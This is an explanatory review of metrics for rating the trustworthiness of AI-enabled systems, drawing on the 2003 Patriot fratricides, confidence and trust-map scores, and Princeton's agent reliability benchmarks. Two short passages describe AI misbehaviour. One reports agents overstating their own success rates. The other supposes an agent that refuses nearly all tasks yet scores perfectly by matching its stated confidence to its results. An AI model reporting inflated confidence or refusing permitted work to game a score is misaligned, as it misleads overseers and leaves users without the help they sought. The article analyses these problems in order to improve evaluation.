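# Quantitative trustworthiness metrics for AI-enabled systems: what they measure and how to validate them before use

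## Trust, trustworthiness and what it means to measure them

A trustworthiness metric is a rule that turns evidence about a system into a number or grade, which should express how far people ought to rely on that system for a given task under given conditions. Developers, testers and governments have proposed many such metrics for AI-enabled systems, meaning products or machines, such as autonomous aircraft or decision aids, in which at least one function depends on an AI model. These metrics are attractive because an officer who has to decide whether a drone goes into service can't interpret a neural network's parameters but can record a grade on a form.

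The vocabulary is confused, though. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a primer for US defence testers, report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and over 60 proposed ways to measure trust in AI and autonomous systems. Much of the confusion comes from using "trust" for something a person feels, something a person does, and a property of a machine.

### Attitude, behaviour, property

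In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it an intention. Lee and See argue against this definition because intentions and actions also depend on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence.

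Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. People may also rely on a system whether or not they trust it. Razin and Alexander describe operators so loaded with explanations that they fall back on the system because they cannot handle more work. A log of how often people accept a machine's advice therefore records reliance and measures trust only indirectly.

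Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves reliance. It is a property of the system, but it always depends on context. Razin and Alexander tie it to the user's goals, the environment and the level of risk, and point out that it changes as a model learns or as conditions diverge from those in the training data.

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness. People tend to over-rely on systems they trust too much and under-rely on those they trust too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. More trust is therefore not always better, and a vendor who raises it without improving the product can make over-reliance more likely.

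Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's capability produces only a small drop in trust. Functional specificity is the extent to which a person trusts each of the machine's functions separately rather than the machine as a whole.

### The Patriot in 2003

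The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system is the standard military example of what happens without that specificity. It is earlier than today's AI-enabled systems, and in 2003 its computer sorted radar tracks by criteria that engineers had programmed. But its operators already had the same role as operators of modern systems, because in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless a human stops it.

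The Patriot missile system went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, but that reputation was based on weak measurement. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16%. The other shots may also have hit, but the Army had not collected the data needed to tell. Earlier that year, GAO had told Congress that the Army's own documents did not support the project manager's figure of 70% success against Iraqi Scud missiles. The system kept its reputation despite these findings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and had warned against its automatic mode in 1992, recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself".

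Patriot units had a good record against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot units engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the transponder that should have identified it as friendly had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the Tornado's crew did not know about. As the aircraft descended, its flight profile met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles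 available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have altered its classification.

Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so that they could check again before anything fired. In Hawley's account, this failed when radar interference produced a false missile track and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

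The Patriot's score over the same few weeks depends on what is counted. Against missiles, it scored close to nine out of nine. It shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in about 20,000. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), named for the US Army's human-factors programme, instead counts engagements by US units, of which two out of eleven, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This last figure comes closest to what an operator needs to know, which is the chance that a symbol on the screen really is a missile. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny rate of misclassification can produce false missiles in numbers comparable to the real ones.

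The tests before the war could hardly have revealed a rate that small. Razin and Alexander list a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Tens of thousands of real flights followed, many with features that no live or simulated test aircraft had shown. Hawley also reports that a series of operational tests had already turned up misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it, so a better metric would not have helped the crews unless they had been shown it.

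Razin and Alexander emphasize the role of misplaced trust in these incidents. In their account, the operators had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles, but failed to question the system because their training had taught them to trust it. Hawley blames the crews less. He thinks they did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the crew in the second incident ever knew they were firing at an aircraft. The British inquiry lists many other causes, including missing identification codes and airspace planning. Over-trust was one of many causes, and probably one that a commander could have corrected. Crews treated the system's record against ballistic missiles as evidence that it could also tell missiles from friendly aircraft, though the evidence for that ability was thin and partly bad.

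### What counts as trustworthiness

To measure trustworthiness itself, a tester must first decide what it includes, and the authorities disagree. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its intended job correctly and consistently, which NIST calls being "valid and reliable". It does not endanger people, property or the environment. It is secure against attack and can recover from shocks. Someone is accountable for it, and information about it is available to the people who deal with it. Those people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means. It protects privacy, and its makers keep harmful bias in check. The first characteristic is necessary for the rest to count. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, expects the characteristics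 to trade off against one another, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The framework, which NIST is now revising, works as a checklist for discussion but does not yield a score.

US defence testers also quote a glossary definition that comes from security. Security specialists consider whether a system keeps its data confidential and intact, and stays available, while somebody is attacking it. That matters for weapons, but it is only part of one of the seven entries on NIST's list. None of the contributory factors that the British inquiry named in the Tornado case was an attack on the Patriot's computer, so a metric based on the security definition alone could have given the system a perfect score that night.

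*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature differently, into eight categories that include usability, compatibility and ethics. It defines a trustworthiness quality as a property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption" in the eyes of stakeholders. This definition mixes trust with trustworthiness, because a confident tone of voice or a good reputation from a previous war promotes reliance whether or not the system merits it.

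For *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues screened the literature down to 128 works and found frameworks with anywhere from five to more than 40 characteristics. They attribute the disagreement to differences in what each author counts as an autonomous system, which aspect of autonomy worries them, whose point of view they take, and how much harm a failure would do in their field. They also find a common core with two parts, ability and assessability. Ability means that the system dependably does what its makers intend. Assessability means that the people concerned can examine that behaviour and justify their confidence in it. They leave privacy and fairness out of the core because these are requirements on what the system should do. Once a project adopts them, meeting them is part of ability, as with any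 other requirement.

This two-part view is clearer, and the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC TS 5723 similarly refers to meeting stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". But the second part, assessability, is contestable. If trustworthiness is purely ability, an opaque system that never fails is fully trustworthy, even though people have trouble finding that out. On the two-part view, the same system falls short. A metric that counts transparency as a component also lets a mediocre system score higher because it is well documented. It seems safer to treat assessability as a condition for knowing a system's trustworthiness and to report it separately.

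Even for household goods, the properties that matter for trustworthiness depend on whose point of view is taken. For users of a robot vacuum cleaner, Máté and colleagues remove safety, security and accountability from the list and add privacy. A certification agency would need to restore the three removed properties. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a scenario when it meets that user's requirements there, and as trustworthy outright only when it does so in every scenario within its intended operating conditions. Under a strict reading, a single failure like the Tornado case means that a system is not trustworthy outright. Anyone who wants a grade instead of a yes or no must decide how to weight the scenarios, which the definition does not cover.

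### What a good measurement would need

Psychologists have long measured abstract properties they cannot see, such as intelligence or anxiety, which they call constructs. Trustworthiness is also a construct, and psychologists' terms for judging a measurement apply well to it.

Content validity is how well the material in a measurement covers the construct. The Patriot's pre-war tests had poor content validity as a measure of safety around friendly aircraft because they sampled so little of the traffic the system would meet. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct. A trustworthiness score should agree with other sound measures of trustworthiness and should not mostly measure something else, such as the polish of the interface. Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with or predicts a separately measured outcome. For a trustworthiness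 metric, the natural outcome is errors in use.

It is easy to validate a trustworthiness score against the wrong criterion. Máté and colleagues recommend checking that scores correlate with stakeholders' perceived trust. A high score for the Patriot missile system in 2003 would have passed that check, because its operators' trust was high. The check shows only that a score matches users' opinions, but calibrated trust requires those opinions to match how trustworthy the system actually is.

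A measurement is reliable if an unchanged system gets about the same score next week or from another assessor. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but wrong. Engineers use "validation" and "reliability" differently, which often causes confusion. NIST defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. These definitions describe the system rather than its score, so an aircraft can be reliable even if its trust score varies from one assessor to another.

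Many AI models attach a confidence score to each decision, and these scores have two further properties. Score calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success, so that decisions scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank right decisions above wrong ones. Suppose an aid classifies 100 radar tracks, gives each a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the operator cannot use the scores to tell which 20 are wrong. A second aid also gets 80 right, but scores each of those 0.99 and each of the 20 errors 0.97. Its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor. An operator who knows to reject decisions scored below 0.98 will catch every error, while one who takes 0.97 at face value will accept all 20.

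Calibrated trust differs from both, despite the shared word, because it describes a person. An operator may ignore an excellent score, or may learn through long practice to trust a machine about the right amount without seeing a score. Resolution, in Lee and See's sense, is the closest human counterpart to discrimination.

### Five kinds of evidence

Proposals for measuring trustworthiness fall into five families, based on the evidence they use. One scores each decision using quantities inside the model as it produces an output. Behavioural profiling runs the system through repeated tests and summarises what it does. Process ratings use the system's documentation to grade how developers built it. Human-factors researchers give users questionnaires and observe how they rely on the system. Safety engineers use failure rates and other evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable,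 usually without a trust score.

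## Scoring each decision from inside the model

An operator can learn little about the case on the screen from an aid's average accuracy. If the aid gets 95% of its classifications right, 50 in every 1,000 are wrong, and the operator can't tell from the average which ones. Catching all 50 means checking all 1,000, unless each output comes with a score that separates likely errors from correct outputs well enough to show the operator where to look first. Even a mediocre score could save a lot of work, which matters most when time is as short as it was for the Patriot crew.

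*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes three uses for such a score. A display can show it to users, and software can use it to override the model and send doubtful cases to a person. Because the score can be computed without knowing the right answer, a run of falling scores can also serve as a warning that conditions have moved away from the training data.

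Most classifiers already attach a confidence score to each output, but Jiang and colleagues argue that raw confidence is poorly calibrated and that rescaling it, the usual remedy, normally leaves the order of the decisions unchanged. An error ranked above a correct answer then stays above it. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence about a decision, including the training data, recognisable features of the input, simulated runs of a plan and the model's gradients.

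### Distances, features and simulated runs

Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score compares a classifier's answer with labelled examples, usually its training data. For each class, the method first discards the most isolated examples, which may be outliers. It then measures the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is the second distance divided by the first. Suppose an aid labels a radar track as a missile. If the nearest known missile track is 2 units away and the nearest known aircraft track is 1 unit away, the score is 0.5, which suggests the label may be wrong. If the aid had labelled the track as an aircraft, the score would have been 2.

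Under some assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most likely label. Jiang and colleagues point out that this agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. If missiles and aircraft sometimes produce the same tracks, even the best classifier will often be wrong about those tracks.

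On five small public datasets, with half the data kept for testing, the Trust Score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifiers' own confidence did. It gave little or no improvement on images, and the result on a dataset with 100 classes was essentially negative. Its advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) also judges an output by its neighbours. It states the general problem as finding a function that takes a new input, the classifier and the labelled training data, and returns one number.

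In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023), Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues object that the Trust Score lacks transparency. Their score checks for features that a person can name. When a detector marks part of an image as a person, separate detectors search the image for a face, a palm and legs. The score is a weighted sum of these features' overlaps with the marked box, counting only overlaps of at least 70%. Compared with confidence alone, the score improved precision (the share of accepted detections that really were people) by about 20% on average. The gain was about 40% at low confidence thresholds and fell to zero at high ones.

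Some of that gain may come from the set-up. Ghobrial and colleagues chose the score's cut-off to maximise F1, which combines precision with the share of people found, and do not describe using separate images to choose it. With the face detector alone, the score had a lower F1 than plain confidence, and it did better only when the legs detector was added. The legs detector was trained on the lower halves of labelled people in COCO, one of the two image collections in the test, so it is close to being a second person detector. Part of the gain could come simply from using two person detectors.

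A score for each detection also cannot flag a person the detector missed. Ghobrial and colleagues therefore add a "suspiciousness" score for the whole image, equal to the total area of its low-confidence boxes. It improved precision by about 5% in finding images with missed people.

Both the Trust Score and the feature score helped least when the underlying model was already accurate or confident. This is a drawback because buyers would want to deploy accurate models.

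Autonomous agents need a different score because they commit to plans instead of labels. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) divide a score they call machine self-confidence into five factors: how well the agent has interpreted the user's intent, how well its model matches the world, how good its planning algorithm is, how favourable the likely outcomes are, and what its past record suggests. They work out formulas for two of these, planning quality and likely outcomes. Their running example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network while evading a pursuer.

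To assess outcomes, software simulates the plan thousands of times before the vehicle sets out and records the total reward of each run. An evaluator sets a minimum acceptable reward. Let U be the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting runs that fall short as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, calculated in the same way. In its simplest form, the score is (U − L)/(U + L), which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a plan is equally likely to beat the minimum by 25 or miss it by 5. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5, and the score is about 0.67, although the plan has only a 50% chance of beating the minimum. A plan with a 99% chance of beating the minimum by 10 and a 1% chance of missing it by 198 also scores about 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score can hide a rare large loss when small gains are likely, and they suggest variants of the formula that would help.

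The score for planning quality compares the agent's planner with a slower one that the evaluator trusts. It measures the distance between the two planners' reward distributions, makes it positive or negative depending on which planner's average reward is higher, and scales it by the range of rewards across many tasks. The result runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners do equally well. The printed formula subtracts the averages in the wrong order, so implementing it as written would give the worse planner the higher score. Because the trusted planner is too slow to use in the field, a neural network trained on 341 random road networks predicts how it would have performed.

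In one test on a network of 13 junctions, planners that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner. On a network of 45 junctions, planners with similar search depths did far worse than one that searched 25 moves ahead. Someone who had watched such planners only on the small network would have overestimated how well they would do on the large one.

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), an earlier account of the framework, uses an athlete to explain the difference between the two factors. Planning quality corresponds to the athlete's ability, and the outcome factor corresponds to the state of the game. A very capable athlete may still be too far behind to win.

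Both calculations assume that the agent's own model of the world is accurate. If the model leaves something out, the simulations leave it out too, and the score stays high. The match between model and world is the factor that should catch this, but it is one of the three without a worked-out formula. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were a simple model of this kind, and simulations based on them would not have shown that a descending Tornado could also meet the criteria.

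### From a cloned observer to a trust map

Intuitive Research and Technology Corporation, an engineering contractor, developed a more ambitious score for military testers and presented it at I/ITSEC, a conference on training and simulation.

Buyers often receive a model without its training data. To address this, Russell, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI to Increase Trust in AI*, propose training a second, more transparent model to copy the original's outputs and then studying the copy, a method they call "Digital Neurology". The paper reports no results but describes a planned trial in the driving simulator CARLA, using PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers a car from camera images. PilotNet has a built-in display of the image regions behind each steering command, so testers could check whether the copy relies on the same regions. This check matters because, as Russell and colleagues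 concede, a copy can reach the same decisions by different reasoning.

A year later, the company's researchers had stopped using the copy and were examining the model itself. *Mapping Trust in AI* (Baugh, Camlic and colleagues, 2024) still describes that model as a black box. However, the paper's metric requires calculating how the output changes with each of the network's parameters, which a buyer cannot do without access to the model's internals.

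The method starts by mapping the inputs, which in the main example are images of flight paths. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Those numbers are the image's coordinates on the map, where similar flight paths are close together.

A second network, the one under test, classifies each flight path as normal or abnormal. Grad-CAM, a standard explanation method, then produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the classification. The software finds the flight's nearest neighbours on the map, warps its image to line up with theirs, and compares the heat maps pixel by pixel. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similarly two heat maps rank the pixels by importance, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A high ρ suggests that the network relied on similar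 image regions to classify similar flights, a property Baugh and colleagues call stability.

Baugh and colleagues adapted this idea from *How Good is your Explanation?* by Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), and changed it a good deal. Fel and colleagues compare heat maps only for the same image, using several models trained on different parts of the data. They avoid comparing different images because two heat maps can highlight the same spot while the models respond to different visual features there. Baugh and colleagues reply that separately trained models may generalise differently and may reveal little about the model under test. That is a fair point, but warping only helps when the same feature appears in different places. It does not address the concern about different features in the same place. The stability measure of Fel and colleagues is also an average over correctly classified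 images, so it needs labelled data and evaluates a model rather than a single new decision.

The other ingredient is uncertainty. Baugh and colleagues estimate how much the output would vary if the network's parameters were slightly different. For each parameter, they multiply the variance of that parameter by the square of the output's sensitivity to it. The sum over all parameters is the prediction variance, Var. They also calculate an effective number of degrees of freedom, ν, which is larger when many parameters share in the variance. The metric then follows in three steps:

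z = arctanh(ρ)

t = z / √(Var/ν)

Trust = 1 − p

The first step stretches the correlation scale near its ends. The second divides stability by uncertainty, as in a signal-to-noise ratio. In the third, p is the two-tailed p-value of t, the share of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom that lies at least as far from zero as t.

Suppose ρ is 0.6, the variance is 2 and ν is 10. Then z is about 0.69, the denominator is √0.2 or about 0.45, and t is about 1.55. Roughly 15% of the distribution lies at least that far from zero, so Trust is about 0.85. Other values give the following results:

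| ρ | Var | ν | t | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| −0.6 | 2 | 10 | −1.55 | 0.85 |

In the third row the heat maps barely agree, but the variance is so small that Trust still reaches 0.95.

### What the uncertainty term contains

The full calculation requires a lot of computation, so Baugh and colleagues also give a faster version that treats the parameters as independent. In that version, most of the uncertainty term cancels out.

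For a network with a single output, the faster version sets each parameter's variance to g² divided by the square of the output's sensitivity to that parameter, where g is the slope of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) with respect to the output. The formula for Var then multiplies by the same squared sensitivity, so every parameter contributes g². With K parameters, Var is Kg² and ν is K. Everything specific to the individual parameters cancels, so the denominator √(Var/ν) is |g| and t is z/|g|.

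This matters because calculating a loss requires the right answer, which nobody has when the system is in use. Baugh and colleagues do not say what replaces it. For the usual classification losses, g depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the class treated as correct. If they used the true labels in their tests, the score was calculated using the answers. If they used the predicted class, the uncertainty term is the network's confidence in another form. They wanted to avoid using that confidence because it tends to be too high.

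They also don't say which version of the metric produced their results. If they used the faster one, that might explain why most abnormal flights were scored as entirely trustworthy although the network was only moderately stable. When a network is very confident, g can be close to zero, and then even a weak correlation gives a large t.

### The tests on flight paths and letters

The main test used 961 images. The 480 normal images show real airline flights between Atlanta and Orlando, taken from the tracking site FlightAware. The researchers made the 481 abnormal ones by varying a set of flight paths they had created by hand. Because only the abnormal flights are artificial, a classifier could do well by picking up some trace of how the images were made. Its heat maps might then agree closely from flight to flight, which the metric would score as stability.

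After training the network, Baugh and colleagues evaluated it on "each of the flight paths". They don't mention holding back any flights for testing, so the scores were probably for flights used in training. People usually need a trust score for new inputs, where networks tend to make more mistakes.

The trust results appear only in figures, mainly the map that colours each flight by its Trust value. The map has two regions of low trust, one along the border between normal and abnormal flights, where the heat maps are unstable, and one containing flights that veer west over Alabama and Mississippi, where the uncertainty is high. Red marks the flights that the network misclassified, but the paper does not count them, report error rates for high-trust and low-trust flights, or compare Trust with the network's own confidence. Readers therefore cannot tell whether flights with a Trust of 0.95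 were classified correctly more often than flights with 0.60.

A second figure shows that trust falls as flights get further from the centre of their class on the map. The method probably produces some of this effect by itself, because an unusual flight has only distant neighbours for comparison.

For the third figure, the researchers trained a new network on handwritten digits, then tested it on digits and on letters, which are out-of-distribution inputs. Most digits scored high and most letters scored low, with little overlap. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it suggests the metric can help to spot unfamiliar inputs. It is weaker evidence about errors. A network that can only answer with a digit gets every letter wrong, so the test does not show whether the score separates correctly classified digits from misclassified ones. Baugh and colleagues attribute the overlap to letters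 that resemble digits, such as B and 8. That is a reasonable explanation, but a B classified as an 8 with a high trust score is the kind of mistake an operator would want the score to catch.

All six authors work for the contractor, so the people who developed the metric also tested it. This is common for a new method, but a buyer should want someone else to repeat the tests.

### What a score of 0.95 means

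The equations do not support Baugh and colleagues' claim that a value of 0.95 means "we can be 95% confident that a prediction is trustworthy".

The null hypothesis here is in effect that the heat maps have no real tendency to agree, so any correlation between them is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least this far from zero if that hypothesis is true. Baugh and colleagues interpret it as the probability of wrongly trusting the prediction. That is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 decisions the heat maps agree only by chance, and that in the other 100 the agreement is real. A cut-off of 0.95 lets through 5% of the 900, or 45 decisions. If it also lets through 80 of the 100, then 45 of the 125 accepted decisions, or 36%, are cases of chance agreement.

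Even this calculation tests only the heat maps, not whether the classification is correct, so rejecting the null hypothesis shows at most that the network treated this flight much as it treated the neighbouring ones. If a network classified flights by a smudge in the corner of the image, for example, its heat maps would all highlight the smudge and ρ would be close to 1, whether or not the classifications were correct.

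The two-tailed test also ignores the sign of ρ, so a ρ of −0.6 gets the same 0.85 as a ρ of 0.6 (last row of the table). A ρ of −0.6 means that the regions that mattered most for this flight tended to matter least for its neighbours, which is the instability the metric should detect. A one-tailed test would be an easy fix.

The distribution of z is harder to fix. To use Student's t distribution, Baugh and colleagues assume that z follows a standard normal distribution. They justify this in a footnote by calling ρ a population statistic, but a population value doesn't vary from sample to sample. The assumption also implies, oddly, that heat maps with no real relationship would have a ρ beyond ±0.59 half of the time. Half of a standard normal distribution lies beyond ±0.67, and a z of ±0.67 corresponds to a ρ of ±0.59.

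This could be wrong in either direction. Chance correlations might be much weaker, since a heat map contains many pixels, or stronger, because warping one image to fit another also aligns their heat maps. A tester could check by training a network on random labels and measuring the values of ρ it produces. The t distribution also requires the numerator and denominator to be independent, but here both come from the same network's response to the same image.

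### Reading the number as a ranking

The metric could still be useful for ranking decisions. Flights whose heat maps match their neighbours' and whose outputs are stable would come first, and a reviewer could start from the bottom of the list. Signed t is better for this than Trust because it puts negative correlations at the bottom and keeps large values distinct instead of rounding them all to 1.00.

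On this reading, 0.85 has no meaning on its own. Choosing a cut-off means checking how often decisions above and below it are right, using labelled cases that the network has not seen, drawn from the intended operating conditions. The ranking would also have to beat the network's own confidence, which takes almost no extra work to obtain. Baugh and colleagues report neither check.

The map is somewhat useful even if the p-value is unreliable. Baugh and colleagues suggested collecting more training examples over Alabama and Mississippi because uncertain flights clustered there. Developers can act on such advice without knowing the exact probability that any one classification is right.

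These scores are unavailable to people who cannot see inside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that users who reach leading models through standard interfaces can get a confidence estimate only by asking the agent for one after it has finished. These estimates can be far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on Google's Gemini predicted a 77% success rate on tasks where the actual rate was 22%.

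*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) derives confidence scores from the internal representations of agents that work through many steps, on the premise that methods built for single answers do not carry over to long tasks. A buyer who wants such scores needs an open-weight model, a developer willing to supply them, or a contract that guarantees access to the model's internals.

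## Profiling behaviour across repeated tests

A buyer who cannot see inside a model can still run the system many times and record what it does. Testers use the records to assess whether the system gives consistent results over time, whether it copes when a server times out or a customer words a request differently, and how much damage its mistakes do. This approach suits software agents (language models connected to tools such as web browsers and databases) because their mistakes can include deleting a file or issuing a wrong refund.

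Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out a detailed version in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Developers usually report only an agent's average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time, so its owner can send those tasks to a person. Another agent with the same average may fail at random, leaving its owner unable to tell which tasks to send. To distinguish such agents, Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions from what engineers and regulators demand in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

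### From repeated runs to twelve scores

They measure the four dimensions with twelve metrics, which all run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best score.

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If four of five runs succeed, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. If three succeed, it scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the metric measures only whether the runs agree. With few runs, the score tends to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree.

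Two more metrics compare the actions an agent took in different runs. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up the booking, checks the refund policy and issues the refund in one run, then swaps the first two steps in another. The first metric compares the mix of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. Both runs contain the same mix, so the pair scores 1. The second metric compares the order of actions. It takes the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other (here two), divides by the length of the longer sequence (here three) and subtracts the result from 1. The pair scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

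The last consistency metric covers cost, time and other resources. For each resource, testers divide the standard deviation across successful runs by the mean. They average these ratios to get v and report e^(−v). If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is 0.61.

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under one type of disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The disturbances are tool faults, paraphrased instructions, and format changes, such as a time given as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

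To measure predictability, testers ask the agent after each task to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded. They score the ratings for calibration and discrimination (where 0.5 is chance). They also compute the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between each stated confidence and the outcome, and depends on both calibration and discrimination.

For safety, the language model GPT-4o checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer paid. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. For harm severity, the worst violation in each offending run is weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. This weighting is lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o place exposure of personal data among high-severity errors, at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the scoring rule counts anything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium,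 at half weight.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. It does not include safety.

### A perfect score for always failing

Rabanser and colleagues want consistency metrics to give full marks to an agent that always fails. If the metrics rose automatically with accuracy, nobody could tell whether anything else about the agent had improved. When the metrics are independent of capability, evaluators can compare two equally accurate agents and see that one of them fails in a way its owner can plan for.

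This independence also means that a useless agent can score highly. For example, an agent might complete one easy task, refuse all the others, and report 100% confidence for the easy task and 0% for the rest. It would score 1.00 overall without breaking any rules, because its runs agree, disturbances don't change its accuracy, and its confidence matches its results exactly.

A system has to do a task to be trustworthy for it, so these scores should not be read as a measure of trustworthiness without the accuracy beside them. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because in AI research it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. They concede that they do not measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is close to NIST's, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or on what range of requests and conditions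 an agent should face. A comment to NIST from Princeton University nevertheless offers the metrics as a way to measure the reliability that NIST's framework calls for. The metrics can supply part of that measurement, but an agent that fails every time is not reliable in NIST's sense.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The experiment covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA, the larger benchmark, has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers and succeed only if they leave the booking database in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They report running each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. GPT-4o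 wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The test software injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores averaged over both benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 71% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and robustness had little room to rise because the older model already scored 0.92. But consistency was 0.72 for both models, so nearly all of the reliability gain came from predictability.

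Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. The table below shows results for three models on the checked airline tasks, with data from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
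| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These figures seem to rest on three runs per task, not five. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three runs of 26 tasks), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five runs of 26 tasks) rounds to it. If so, an outcome consistency of 0.83 means that GPT-5.5's three runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks, compared with 20 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Consistency improved very little, although accuracy nearly quadrupled.

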